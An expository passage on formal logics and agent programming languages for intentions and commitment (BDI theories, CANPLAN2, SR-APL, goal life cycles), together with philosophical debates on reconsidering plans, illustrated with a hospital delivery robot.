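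Singh's agents choose an action only if they know that, whatever its outcome, they will know how to continue. This explains success better than stubbornness does, but few real actions meet the standard. Singh's example is that he knows how to drive to work, but will get there only if the car doesn't break down and the bridge doesn't collapse. He therefore limits the guarantee to normal conditions. He leaves open how to work out which conditions are normal. That would require solving two old problems in AI: listing everything that could prevent an action and listing everything the action would change. A robot with a false belief about the lift does not know how to deliver by lift, so the theorem does not apply to it.

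### The other idealisations

Assuming logical omniscience lets a proof move from what the robot intends to what it believes without having to show that the robot has drawn the inference. If the robot's beliefs about the pharmacy queue, the speed of the lift and the distance to the ward together imply that it cannot arrive by noon, the ideal robot already believes that it will be late, whereas a real robot may set off because it has not added up the times.

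An omniscient agent also believes the success theorems, which seems to expose it to a problem that Drew McDermott raised in 1982. A rescuer intends to save a girl, Little Nell, and is confident that his plan will work. He concludes that she will be safe, and drops the intention because she no longer needs rescuing. Rao and Georgeff reply that their agent can also work out that it may fail if something forces it into unintended actions or if it loses its beliefs. In their handbook survey *BDI Logics*, Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) attribute the solution to branching time. The rescuer believes only that she is safe in some possible future, and she may come to harm in others, so he has no reason to drop his intention.

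Rao and Georgeff point to the minimal models of the logician Brian Chellas as a way to weaken omniscience. In these models, an agent need not believe every logical truth or every consequence of its beliefs. They expect this to solve only part of the problem. Meyer and colleagues describe a similar construction for preferences, by Su and others, in which an agent need not prefer the side effects of what it prefers. But then an agent that prefers p and q together need not prefer p. For example, a robot could prefer that the patient receive medicine and water without preferring that the patient receive medicine.

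Consistency keeps the notion of a goal meaningful, because an agent with inconsistent goals would have no goal worlds, and every statement would then count as a goal. KARO, a logic by Meyer and colleagues, relaxes the consistency requirement. It places no consistency condition on desires, and it defines a goal as something that the agent desires, that is not yet true, and that some sequence of the agent's actions would achieve. KARO applies this test to each goal separately, so the robot can have both the delivery by noon and a full battery by noon as goals, even if no plan achieves both. Sadek proposes another weakening, in which the worlds an agent prefers need only overlap with those it believes possible. The agent still cannot prefer that p be false while believing that p is true, but it no longer has to prefer everything it believes.

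The next idealisation concerns what the agent notices:

AI7: done(e) → BEL(done(e))

Here "done" covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. The robot always knows that it has pressed the call button, but it may not know whether the press worked. Knowing what it has done lets the robot keep its place in the plan. The survival condition in Theorem 3 relies on this knowledge too, because the belief that survives includes the belief that the robot has done x. A robot that restarts in the corridor with an empty memory violates AI7. The formal theory covers only one agent, whose actions never overlap with anyone else's. If a designer added the hospital's technicians to the theory without changing AI7, the robot would have to notice a technician switching off the lift from another floor.

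Meyer and colleagues report two proposals that allow for agents that cannot always control or observe the outcomes of their actions. Lorini and Herzig distinguish attempting an action from performing it. If an agent intends to attempt an action and the action is feasible, the action takes place; otherwise there may be only the attempt. Herzig and Longin consider a general who sends a message and believes that he will never learn whether it arrived. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, he can have the message's arrival as a goal, though he believes he will never be in a position to drop that goal as achieved. Herzig and Longin redefine the goal as coming to believe that the message has arrived. The general cannot have this goal, because he is sure that he will never come to believe it.

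Finally, under AI4, an agent that intends something believes that it intends it. This allows the robot to use its own plans as premises. The axiom does not include the converse, so an agent may still believe that it has an intention it lacks. Cohen and Levesque do not make the corresponding assumption about preferences. Meyer and colleagues consider it natural to add one, so that an agent always knows what it prefers and what it does not.

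### Stopping too early and waiting too long

Without AI10, a single-minded robot can have false beliefs. If wards 2 and 3 have identical doors, the robot might leave the medicine in ward 2 and still believe φ. AI9b, the axiom of single-minded commitment, then lets it drop the intention, and it goes to recharge. The robot has complied with every remaining axiom, and the conclusion of Theorem 1 is true of it because it came to believe that it had succeeded.

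Nothing in the logic gives this robot a reason to check. Since it believes φ, it has no belief world in which it is in the wrong ward. The logic also makes every agent certain of its own accuracy. If the robot believes any statement p, it also believes "if I believe p, p is true". If it does not believe p, then by an axiom of the belief logic it believes that it does not, so it still believes the conditional, because it believes the "if" part is false. Even without AI10, then, the robot believes that AI10 holds for it. Degrees of belief would allow it to be fairly sure of the ward and still look for a second sign. Herzig and Longin's definition makes the problem worse, because a robot whose goal is to *believe* that the medicine has arrived has fully achieved it in ward 2.

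In a different case, the robot gives up although it could have delivered. A technician has repaired the lift but left the "out of service" sign on the door. The robot reads the sign, stops believing that delivery by lift is an option, and drops the intention, as AI9b permits. Theorem 1(b) does not apply, because it requires the robot to keep believing in the option. Restricting AI10 to beliefs about the present would not rule this case out, because "the lift will never run again" is a belief about the future.

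Even the full version of AI10 would not be enough, because a single-minded robot may also give up when it is merely in doubt. If it reads the sign and suspends judgement, it has no false belief about the lift and satisfies AI10, but it may still abandon an errand it could have completed. Theorem 2 avoids this only by keeping the premise from Theorem 1(b).

The robot can also persist when it should stop. Suppose the lift is beyond repair, but the building's status feed still lists it as running, and the robot trusts the feed. The robot waits at the doors, knowing that it has not delivered but still believing that it can. If this never changes, AI9b requires it to keep the intention forever, because neither condition for dropping it ever holds. But AI8 requires it to drop the intention at some point on every path. The two axioms contradict each other here, so no model of the theory contains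 such a path.

AI8 and AI9b together imply that the robot will eventually believe either that it has delivered or that it may be unable to, but neither axiom provides anything that would change its mind, so the theory assumes the discovery the robot needs to make. It also sets no limit on how long the discovery may take, so it allows a robot to wait at a dead lift for a year. Writing the noon deadline into φ helps, because the robot will give up once its clock passes noon, but by then it has lost the time it could have used to find a porter.

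KARO avoids statements about the endless future by giving agents explicit actions for taking on and dropping commitments. Meyer and colleagues show that if an agent is committed to an action that it no longer knows to be possible, it knows that it can drop the commitment. The waiting robot cannot know that a dead lift is running, but this result would release it only if it realised that its information about the lift falls short of knowledge. KARO assumes that agents who do not know something know that they do not know it, and a robot that trusts a false status report does not meet this assumption.

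*Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* comes closer to handling the case. In it, Singh rejects the idea that commitment is just persistence. His example is Joe, who intends to go to Mars but gives up when he realises he does not want to suffer through the training. Joe has not reached Mars or found the trip impossible, and he may still want the fame that was his reason for going, so on Cohen and Levesque's definition he must carry on. Singh instead measures commitment by the most effort an agent is willing to spend, a limit set by the benefit it expects. Once the agent has spent well over that limit, or has tried all the safe, low-effort means it knows, it reconsiders and either drops the intention or renews it with a new limit.

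If the delivery is worth ten minutes of waiting, the robot will reconsider some time after ten minutes, even if it still believes the lift works. The rule depends on how long the robot has waited, which it can track even when it is wrong about the lift. But if it still trusts the status feed when it reconsiders, it may decide to wait another ten minutes.

### Specifications of an ideal

The usual defence of these theories is that they describe an ideal agent, which no machine has to match exactly. Cohen and Levesque offer their principles as specifications for artificial agents and as an approximation to a theory of human action. Rao and Georgeff say that their commitment strategies are not sufficient to describe realistic rational agents. On this view, real robots' failure to draw some conclusions doesn't count against logical omniscience, just as people getting sums wrong doesn't count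 against arithmetic.

This is a good defence of the assumptions about reasoning. An agent can come closer to consistency and closure by thinking for longer or using better algorithms, so a designer can use the ideal to judge what would count as an improvement. AI10 is a different kind of assumption, because even a perfect reasoner will form a false belief if it reads an out-of-date sign, and may be entirely rational in doing so. Whether the robot satisfies AI10 depends partly on whether technicians remember to take signs down, which the robot's designer cannot specify.

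One could still treat true beliefs as an operating condition, like the maximum load for which engineers certify a lift. The theorems would then be useful for diagnosis. If a single-minded robot drops its intention and the medicine is not in ward 3, either it falsely believed that it had delivered the medicine or it stopped believing that it could. Its logs may show which. Engineers also specify that an overloaded lift should keep its doors open and sound an alarm, but the commitment axioms contain no comparable instruction for a robot whose beliefs are false.

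The most obvious instruction to add is a time limit, such as dropping the intention after twenty minutes at the lift doors. This would satisfy AI8 but violate AI9b, because the robot still believes it can deliver and knows it has not. A designer who wants to keep both axioms has to make the wait change the robot's beliefs, so that after twenty minutes it doubts that the lift will ever come. If the lift starts running a minute later, the robot will have given up on a delivery it could have made.

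## How agent programs store, pursue and drop goals

The commitment axioms specify how an agent should behave, but it cannot decide what to do by proving theorems from them, because a proof may take any amount of time. In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff turned the theory into a loop of simple steps, then simplified the loop until it could run in real time. Their program keeps separate stores of beliefs, desires and intentions, along with a queue of events.

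### One turn of the interpreter

Suppose the robot has collected the medicine and must now take it upstairs. Each numbered line below is a step of Rao and Georgeff's interpreter, the program that runs the agent. The result for the robot follows the arrow.

```
repeat:
  1. list the options for each event in the queue
       "get the medicine upstairs"  ->  ride the lift, or find a porter
  2. choose among the options
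       ->  ride the lift
  3. add the chosen plan to the intentions
       ->  the lift plan goes on top of the delivery plan
  4. carry out one action, if an intention calls for it now
       ->  press the call button
  5. collect new events
       ->  the camera reads "out of service" on the lift door
  6. drop whatever has succeeded
       ->  nothing yet
  7. drop whatever has become impossible
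       ->  the lift plan
```

The options in line 1 come from the plan library. Each plan has an invocation condition (the event that triggers it), a precondition (what must hold before the agent can use it) and a body of actions and subgoals. The lift plan's precondition is that the lift is in service, and its body is to press the call button, wait for the doors, roll in and choose a floor. The program checks preconditions against the robot's beliefs, so if the robot wrongly believes that no porter is on duty, the options won't include the porter plan.

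Rao and Georgeff let the designer supply the procedure that makes the choice in line 2. In line 3, the program stores an intention as a stack of plans. The delivery plan is at the bottom, and its current step is "get the medicine upstairs". The lift plan on top of it carries out that step. When the top plan finishes, the program removes it and continues with the next step of the delivery. A robot with several errands has several stacks, and the program can run them in parallel or hold one back until some condition is met.

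Because the program carries out at most one action per turn, the robot can take in new information between pressing the button and waiting for the doors. The published loop has no separate step for updating beliefs, so the example assumes the robot updates them as it collects events in line 5. The robot now believes the lift is out of service, so line 7 removes the lift plan but keeps the delivery.

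Rao and Georgeff add a procedure at the end of the loop that controls which changes to the intentions become events. If the loss of the lift plan becomes an event, the program looks for another way upstairs on the next turn and finds the porter. Otherwise it does not react, and the delivery stalls. Designers can use this procedure to implement different commitment strategies.

The general form of the loop is an idealisation, because line 7 requires the program to find everything its beliefs rule out, and no algorithm can do this for beliefs in an expressive logic. The working systems therefore store only simple facts about the present, with no "or" and no "if". The robot can record that the main lift is running, or record that it has stopped, but it can't record that one of the hospital's two lifts is running if it doesn't know which.

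Rao and Georgeff's main application was OASIS, an air traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. The agent that sequences arrivals is single-minded about its schedule. It keeps the schedule until it believes all the aircraft have landed in the scheduled order, or until it no longer believes the next aircraft can meet its assigned time. A change in the wind does not by itself make the agent recalculate, although classical decision theory would require it to.

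### Event goals and declarative goals

In many BDI programs, a goal is only an event that triggers a plan. When the request "deliver the medicine" enters a robot's queue, the program selects a delivery plan and then tracks only that plan. The goal disappears once the plan's last step is done. A declarative goal instead stores the state that the robot should bring about, such as "the medicine is in ward 3", and the program compares that state with the robot's beliefs.

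Suppose the plan is to open the drawer at the pharmacy for a minute, ride up to ward 3, open the drawer there for a minute, and return. The pharmacist is busy and puts nothing in the drawer. Every step of the plan still works, so the robot goes up and comes back with an empty drawer. The robot has a weight sensor, so it correctly believes that the medicine never left the pharmacy. If the program holds an event goal, it has nothing to compare this belief with. It deletes the goal because the plan has ended, and the robot goes to recharge. If the program holds a declarative goal, it finds that the robot does not believe the medicine is in ward 3, and it looks for a plan again.

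In *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (2013), Harland, Morley and colleagues describe a similar incident with Sojourner, the rover that NASA landed on Mars in 1997. One day it was instructed to back up to a rock, place a spectrometer on it, take measurements and drive to another rock. The rover did not line up correctly with the first rock, so it collected no useful data, and it could not visit that rock again. If it had stored the goal of having usable measurements, it might have stayed to try again, but only if it could recognise a useless reading.

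A plan can also fail, or become pointless, while the goal is within reach. In the survey *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, Khan (2007) describes a hungry cat that plans to leap onto a chair and from there onto a table with food on it. If someone moves the chair, the plan fails, although there may be another way to the food. If the food happens to be on the chair, the cat reaches it after one leap, but a program that stores only the plan still sends the cat on to the table. A programmer can write rules that cancel the plan once the cat has its food, but the food may turn up at any stage, so in one of the languages Khan surveys, a plan with three actions needs three such rules, one for each stage.

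Designers do not always want an agent to store a goal as a state. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues distinguish goals to perform a task from goals to achieve a state in *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*. An agent with three identical goals to perform a task does the task three times, but one with three identical goals to achieve a state may need to act only once. If ward 3 orders the same medicine three times, a robot whose goal is "the medicine is in ward 3" may count all three orders as complete after one trip. That is correct if the extra orders are duplicates, but not if the ward needs three doses.

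A declarative goal also depends on where the robot's beliefs come from. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) presents CANPLAN2, a language with both kinds of goal. After each action, a CANPLAN2 program adds the action's expected effects to the agent's beliefs. If the designer has listed "the medicine is in ward 3" as an effect of opening the drawer there, the robot with the empty drawer believes it has delivered the medicine. Its declarative goal then counts as achieved and does no better than the event goal. A scanner in the ward that reported no medicine would remove the false belief in time, because the program takes in sensor reports after each action and before it updates its goals.

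### When a plan fails

Sardina and Padgham compare how agent languages handle failure, using the example of a thirsty agent who goes to a shop for a can of soda. The soda has sold out, but the shop has bottled water. In AgentSpeak, an influential BDI language, the agent may drop the whole goal of quenching her thirst because she can't take the next step in her current plan. In CANPLAN2's predecessors, she may wait indefinitely for a delivery of soda. In CANPLAN2, she gives up on soda and buys water.

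Jason, a later version of AgentSpeak, leaves more to the programmer. According to Khan, it turns a failure into a new event and looks for a plan to handle it. If the programmer has not written one, Jason drops the intention.

A declarative goal in CANPLAN2 has the form Goal(s, e, f), which means "reach the state s using the plans for event e, and fail if f becomes true". For the robot, s is "the medicine is in ward 3", e is the request to deliver, and f might be "noon has passed". The program collects all the plans for e, starts one whose context condition (the counterpart of Rao and Georgeff's precondition) holds according to the robot's beliefs, and keeps the others in reserve. If the plan gets stuck, the program switches to a reserve plan that can start immediately. If there is none, it waits, since the obstacle may be temporary. If none of the plans reaches s, the program restores the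 full set and starts again.

When a plan fails, the program looks for a replacement at the lowest level first. If "ride a lift" is a subgoal with one plan for the main lift and another for the goods lift, a robot that finds the main lift out of order will try the goods lift before it gives up on lifts and looks for a porter. This preserves as much of the robot's earlier work as possible.

Sardina and Padgham call an agent single-minded if it has no active declarative goal whose success or failure condition it believes to be true. They prove that an agent that starts out single-minded stays that way, because the program updates its goals at the end of every cycle. Their definition approximates Rao and Georgeff's axiom, under which an agent drops a goal when it no longer believes that success is possible. A CANPLAN2 program instead tests for a failure condition that the programmer wrote in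 advance.

The difference matters when both lifts are out of order and no porter is on duty. The robot has no plan it can carry out, but its goal has not failed, because its failure condition, f, is met only at noon, so it waits until then. If the programmer had not supplied a failure condition, the robot would wait until a lift worked or a porter came, however long that took.

Restarting can also trap the robot in a loop. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge that their restart rule treats a true context condition as good reason to expect the plan to work. If that assumption is wrong, the agent may keep running plans that never reach the goal. With the busy pharmacist, the context condition is true every time and the program doesn't count failed trips, so the robot could carry an empty drawer up and down until noon.

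### The life cycle of a goal

CANPLAN2 has no way to put a goal on hold. Harland and colleagues add one, as part of a life cycle with five states. A new goal is *pending* until the agent decides what to do with it. Once the goal is *active*, the agent finds and runs a plan for it. A *suspended* goal is on hold, and the agent may return to it later. A goal is *aborting* while the agent cleans up after abandoning it. The fifth state, *monitoring*, is for goals to keep a condition true, such as the battery charge staying above 10 per cent. The agent acts on these goals only when it believes that the condition has failed or predicts that it will.

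A goal of reaching a state has a context in which it applies, a success condition and a failure condition. A programmer could write the robot's errand as:

achieve(the order stands, the medicine is in ward 3, noon has passed and the medicine is not in ward 3)

New beliefs drive most of the transitions. They even drive those that depend on a decision, because the program records a decision to suspend goal g by adding suspend(g) to the agent's beliefs. For the delivery, the main transitions are:

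| New belief | State of the goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The order stands, and the robot has decided to start | Pending | The goal becomes active and the program looks for a plan |
| The medicine is in ward 3 | Pending, active or suspended | The program drops the goal as achieved |
| Noon has passed and the medicine is not in ward 3 | Pending, active or suspended | The program drops the goal as failed |
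| The robot has decided to suspend the delivery, for instance to clear a corridor | Pending or active | The goal becomes suspended |
| The robot has decided to resume the delivery | Suspended | The goal becomes active again |
| The robot has decided to think again about whether to deliver | Suspended | The goal returns to pending |
| The robot has decided to abort the delivery | Active or suspended | The program runs any clean-up steps, then removes the goal |

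The program makes every change its new beliefs require before it takes another step in any plan. If the robot learns in the lift lobby that a nurse has already delivered the medicine, it does not press the call button.

Dropping a goal and aborting it have different consequences. Suppose the doctor cancels the order while the robot is in the corridor with the medicine. If the program drops the goal, the robot still has the medicine in its drawer but no goal that would make it take the medicine anywhere. If the program aborts the goal, it first runs a clean-up routine, which might send the robot back to the pharmacy.

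In Harland and colleagues' version, the program drops a goal without clean-up when the goal succeeds or fails. In the earlier version by Thangarajah and colleagues, the program runs the clean-up routine in these cases too, if a plan is in progress. The earlier rule suits a hospital robot better. If a nurse fetches a second box of the same medicine, the robot's goal is achieved, but the robot still has to return its own box. Harland and colleagues also assume that clean-up routines never fail, but a robot that has to return a box to the ground floor could not do so if the lift were broken.

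If the program cannot find any plan for an active goal, Harland and colleagues have it drop the goal. They argue that keeping the goal makes sense only if a later search is likely to find a plan, and that an agent that keeps such goals might end up with many suspended ones. CANPLAN2 instead keeps the goal and waits. If the goal requires a lift that is out of order, waiting is better when the repair will take ten minutes, and dropping the goal is better when it will take all day. Neither rule uses an estimate of how long the fault will last. Harland and colleagues leave open how an agent should decide whether to suspend, abort or drop a goal, and specify only what happens after it decides.

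### Plans that block each other

A program can handle each of its goals sensibly and still adopt plans that block one another. Khan (2018), in *Rational Agents*, gives the example of an agent with a blue, a yellow, a green and a red block on a table. It can stack blocks but not unstack them. It wants to build two towers, one with green on any colour but yellow and a less important one with blue on any colour but red. A typical BDI program might choose green on blue for the first tower and blue on green for the second, since each plan would work on its own. If the agent then puts blue on green, it can no longer build the more important tower. It could have built both towers by putting green on red and blue on yellow.

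Khan points out that many real tasks are just as hard to undo, including errands with a deadline and deliveries that use up a battery. A programmer could give every plan conditions that rule out clashes with every other plan, but Khan considers this too great a burden. Khan and Lespérance explain in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language* that, for efficiency, existing languages ignore an agent's other intentions when selecting a plan. CANPLAN2 has this limitation too, although Sardina and Padgham sketch a rule for rejecting a new goal that conflicts with an active one.

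Khan and Lespérance's language, SR-APL, ranks goals by priority and checks plans as well as goals for conflicts. The agent must know of at least one possible course of action that would achieve all its goals and complete all its plans. The agent with the blocks would therefore never adopt the plan to put blue on green. The robot could likewise refuse a route that would get the medicine upstairs but leave too little charge for its next delivery.

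The two languages also differ in how their agents drop goals. SR-APL follows Khan's model of a "committed" agent, which permanently drops a goal once it knows that the goal is impossible or conflicts with what it knows and its more important goals. The programmer does not have to foresee the reason and write it into a failure condition. If the lifts were beyond repair and there was no other way up, an SR-APL robot that knew this would be free for other work immediately, while a CANPLAN2 robot would wait until noon.

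However, permanently dropping a goal is risky for an agent that may be wrong. SR-APL avoids this risk by working with knowledge, which in the ordinary sense cannot be false. Suppose a designer replaced knowledge with fallible beliefs, and the robot took an old "out of service" sign to mean that it could never deliver. It would drop the delivery goal for good and would not readopt it after seeing the lift move a minute later. The CANPLAN2 robot would still have its goal and could take the lift up.

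Khan acknowledges that committed agents are somewhat overcommitted, since they ignore a more valuable goal if it conflicts with one they have already adopted. SR-APL also requires a description of the domain that determines every fact about the starting state of the world. Khan presents SR-APL as an ideal that shows how much rationality practical languages give up, not as a language for practical use.

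### Assumptions built into the programs

All these programs rely largely on plans that people write by hand. A programmer can add a plan for a special case without changing the existing ones. Rao and Georgeff report that when plans replaced Fortran rules in an air-combat simulator, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. But an agent that only selects from its plan library cannot do anything that its designers left out. The aircraft agents in OASIS had plans only for the most fuel-efficient trajectories, although an aircraft could also have met its arrival time by flying low at full speed. If nobody has written a plan for handing medicine to a porter, the robot will wait at a lift that isn't working, even with a porter standing next to it, unless its designer has added a planner or a learning component.

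The programs also assume that the conditions attached to plans and actions are correct. To keep their rules simple, Harland and colleagues assume that an action succeeds if its precondition follows from the agent's beliefs and fails otherwise. In this model, a robot that believes the lift has power always succeeds in calling it, even if the wiring is broken. The model also cannot represent a call button that works 60 times in 100.

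Finally, the programs assume that sensor reports are correct. In CANPLAN2, the program adds a fact to the agent's beliefs when the sensors report it as true and deletes it when they report it as false. It requires only that the sensors never report the same fact as both true and false at once. Rao and Georgeff mention in a footnote that systems may have built-in assumptions about sensor accuracy, which sometimes fail in practice.

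A single wrong reading can therefore end a goal, for example if the scanner in ward 3 misidentifies another box as the robot's medicine. The next reading may correct the belief, but the agent has already dropped the goal. Programmers can recover it in CANPLAN2 by writing rules that make an agent adopt a goal whenever it has certain beliefs. With a rule that applies when an order is open and the medicine is not in ward 3, the corrected reading would restart the delivery.

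## Whether it is rational to keep a plan after circumstances change

Agent programs keep or drop goals by rules that their designers write, but a program can follow its rules and still keep a plan it should have dropped. To judge the rules, a designer needs to know when it is rational to keep a plan after circumstances change. Philosophers disagree about this, partly because they disagree about whether forming an intention gives an agent any reason to carry it out.

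### Whether an intention is a reason

Suppose the robot adopts a plan to reach ward 3 by climbing the lift shaft. The plan was a bad idea before the robot adopted it and still is. But if intentions were reasons, the robot would now have a reason to climb the shaft that it lacked a minute ago. Bratman called this bootstrapping and argued that no agent can create a reason this way. Broome (2005) agrees in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, because an end may be "pointless, stupid or harmful" and adopting it does not change that.

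Intentions nevertheless seem to make some difference to what is rational. In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, Mintoff (2022) gives the example of a lawn that is not worth mowing. If the owner decides to mow it and does so, we would not normally call him irrational. An agent that breaks the norm of means-end coherence also seems irrational. The puzzle is how intending an end can commit an agent to the means without giving it a reason to take them.

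Broome's solution depends on the difference between two claims:

- The robot has a reason to (take the means if it intends the end).
- If the robot intends the end, it has a reason to take the means.

Only the second claim allows bootstrapping, and Broome denies that it follows from the first. He compares the inference to a familiar fallacy about necessity. It is necessarily true that if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. Tom is a bachelor, but it does not follow that he is necessarily unmarried, because he could have married.

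The philosopher Joseph Raz defends the inference. An agent can satisfy the first claim either by taking the means or by giving up the end, so Raz concludes that it has a reason to do each. Broome replies with the case of someone who has a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. Eating lunch and killing himself would both prevent hunger, but he has a reason only to eat. Similarly, a robot that intends to climb the shaft, and believes it must first force the doors, can restore coherence by abandoning the climb, and it may have no reason to force the doors.

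Broome leaves open whether agents always have a reason to be coherent, but Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 that they do not. A review in *Mind* of Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality* attributes to Kolodny the worry that there seems to be no good answer to why we should always comply with coherence requirements. It is hard to see what coherence adds to the reasons an agent already has. If the delivery is worth making, the reasons for making it already support taking the means. If climbing the shaft is dangerous, the danger already counts against the plan.

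One defense of coherence is that an agent can check whether its attitudes fit together but cannot directly check whether its beliefs are true. Incoherence is then a useful sign of error, though many errors leave its attitudes coherent.

A middle position is that intentions make a difference only as tie-breakers, when an agent has sufficient reason for more than one option. Brunero's *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection* attributes this view to Scanlon and Chang. Abraham's choice is similar, but without a tie. God has told him to sacrifice his son. Suppose the values at stake are too different to compare precisely, so that obeying and refusing are not equally good, but neither is better. Abraham could reasonably set out for the mountain and then reasonably turn back at its foot. But he would then have damaged his son's trust for nothing, and would have done better to stay at home.

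In *Are intentions reasons?*, Broome (2001) uses the example of Abraham, whose intention binds him unless he repudiates it, though he may repudiate it without a reason. Bratman requires more stability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), he came to recognise a general rational pressure to keep a plan as long as there is no problem with it. An agent with false beliefs may be unable to tell whether its plan has a problem.

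### Good habits on a bad day

Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report. It records what the agent judged desirable given its beliefs at the time, and if those beliefs turn out to be wrong, the agent has no general reason to act on it. Bratman objects that Davidson overlooks the effort of reopening a decision. Other plans may depend on the old one, so changing it can require a good deal of further planning.

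Suppose the robot is on its way to the main lift when it learns that the goods lift has no queue. It can still use the main lift, so it is not obliged to reconsider, but the news gives it some reason to. If it reconsidered, it would switch lifts. If working out the new route would take two minutes, reconsidering is worthwhile if switching would save ten minutes, but not if it would save only one.

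An agent cannot make this calculation every time it learns something, because the calculation also takes time. People mostly rely on habits that determine which news makes them reconsider. Bratman therefore evaluates reconsideration at two levels. A habit is reasonable if its expected long-term effect on the satisfaction of the agent's rational desires is good enough. Reconsidering or not reconsidering in a particular case is reasonable if it comes from a reasonable habit. It is reasonable to act on an intention if it was reasonable to form it and has been reasonable not to reconsider it. This can explain why the man mowing his lawn does not seem irrational, provided that his original decision was reasonable, but it does not help the robot that plans to climb the shaft.

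Bratman also favours habits of keeping or reconsidering plans that make an agent predictable, because other people and the agent's later self rely on its plans. For example, a writer can accept sacrifices early in writing a long book if she trusts herself not to abandon it at the first difficulty.

Suppose the robot hears grinding in the lift shaft. It can ignore the noise or call the maintenance desk, which takes two minutes and would always reveal the danger. One grinding noise in 20 precedes a breakdown that would trap the robot for 30 minutes, so ignoring the noise loses a minute and a half on average and is better than calling. This morning, however, the lift is about to fail. The robot believes the lift will work, ignores the noise as usual, and is trapped for 30 minutes.

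On the two-level account, the robot behaved reasonably, and this seems correct. It could not distinguish this noise from the harmless ones, and calling every time would have been worse. Its plan still rested on a false belief and failed, but the account is a standard for the agent's conduct, not for whether its plan was right about the world.

The verdict is less clear if the false belief concerns the habit itself. Suppose the lift has aged, and one noise in five now precedes a breakdown. Ignoring a noise now delays the robot by six minutes on average, but the robot still uses the old figure. The habit is reasonable by the robot's estimate but not by the true figure. Bratman's test refers to the habit's *expected* effect, which could be based on either one. If we use the robot's estimate, we approve a habit that regularly traps it in lifts. If we use the true figure, we may call the robot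 unreasonable for missing something it had no evidence of. Either way, the robot also needs some way to review its habits, for example by counting how often a noise precedes a breakdown.

Bratman limits the account in response to an objection that J. J. C. Smart raised against rule-utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best consequences. Suppose someone keeps promises because the practice has good consequences, and then meets a case where breaking one would clearly be better. Smart calls keeping the promise anyway rule-worship. An agent could make the same mistake with its habits. Bratman replies that if it is obvious to an agent that reconsidering is worth the effort, the agent must reconsider, unless it has a special reason to distrust its own judgement. This helps only when the agent can see the problem, and nothing was obvious to the robot that heard the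 grinding.

Bratman suggests that designers of artificial agents may not need this restriction. A designer can choose the strategy with the best overall results and build it in, even if it sometimes makes the machine keep an obviously bad plan. The designer considers only the strategy, so nobody has to accept it while also seeing a decisive case against following it. But this relies on the designer's estimates, and if they are out of date, a robot that is allowed to override its habit in obvious cases is better protected than one that is not.

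### The toxin puzzle

In Bratman's ordinary cases, something has changed since the agent made its plan. Gregory Kavka invented a case in 1983 in which nothing unexpected happens. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you meet the condition, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning, whether or not you then drink. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

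Let M be the value of the money to you and T the cost of the illness, with M much greater than T. The payoffs are:

| | You drink | You do not drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to drink at midnight | M − T | M |
| You did not intend to drink at midnight | −T | 0 |

By the afternoon, the row is settled. Not drinking is better by T in both rows, so if you choose by future consequences, you will not drink. You know this at midnight, and it is hard to see how you can intend to do something you are confident you will not do. Although you would happily accept a day's illness for a million dollars, choosing sensibly prevents you from earning it.

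A *sophisticated* chooser accepts this result. It works backwards, predicting what it will do at each later point and then choosing the best plan that its later self will follow. Its later self would not follow "Intend to drink, then drink", so the chooser does not form the intention and gets 0.

A *resolute* chooser forms the intention and then drinks, for a payoff of M − T. Edward McClennen defends this strategy with a version in which a machine also tests whether you are able to act on your plan, so you can't hope to get M by intending to drink and then changing your mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and David Gauthier hold that rationality consists in following the way of deliberating that best serves one's concerns, rather than choosing the best act on each occasion. People who deliberate resolutely end up richer in cases like this.

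In the toxin puzzle, many philosophers find it absurd to drink the toxin when the money is already in the bank. Bratman agrees with McClennen that plans should have some stability, but he thinks drinking the toxin takes this too far. When the afternoon comes, drinking obviously brings only pain, so Bratman's restriction on stability requires the agent to reconsider. *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner, 2024) derives an optimal course of action, but it does not settle the dispute, because Wapner considers that action irrational and the model useless to a rational player.

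Resolute choice does not require an agent to keep every plan. One of Gauthier's principles, as listed by MacIntosh (2022), is that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect to end up worse off than if you had never formed it. If you have been paid, drinking leaves you with M − T, which is better than the 0 you would have had without the intention, so the principle does not forbid it. But suppose you check your account and find it empty because the billionaire was lying. Drinking would now leave you with −T, which is worse than 0, so you should not drink. A resolute agent can therefore abandon a plan when it discovers that a belief behind the plan was false, provided the mistake is large enough to make the whole plan a loss.

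### Temptation

Temptation is a more common reason to abandon a plan without learning anything new. People and other animals give extra weight to rewards that are close in time, which can reverse their preferences. Someone who plans to save for retirement may prefer to spend the money on a treat whenever a payment is due.

The robot would behave the same way if its program divided the value of each reward by one plus the delay in minutes. Suppose recharging is worth 5, the delivery is worth 10, and the robot has time for only one of them before noon. It will pass a charger after 10 minutes and, if it doesn't stop, reach ward 3 after 13. At the start, recharging scores 5/11, or about 0.45, and the delivery scores 10/14, or about 0.71, so the robot plans to deliver. Two minutes before the charger, the scores are equal. At the charger, recharging scores 5 and the delivery 2.5, so the robot stops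 to recharge, even though its beliefs about the hospital were true throughout.

A sophisticated robot would foresee this and not rely on driving past the charger. It might take another corridor, even if that added four minutes to the trip, because the delivery would still score 10/18, or about 0.56, at the start. People also limit their own later choices. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and an employee can sign up for automatic pension payments with a penalty for withdrawals. A resolute robot would take the short route, intending to drive past the charger. It would save the four minutes only if it kept to that plan when it got there.

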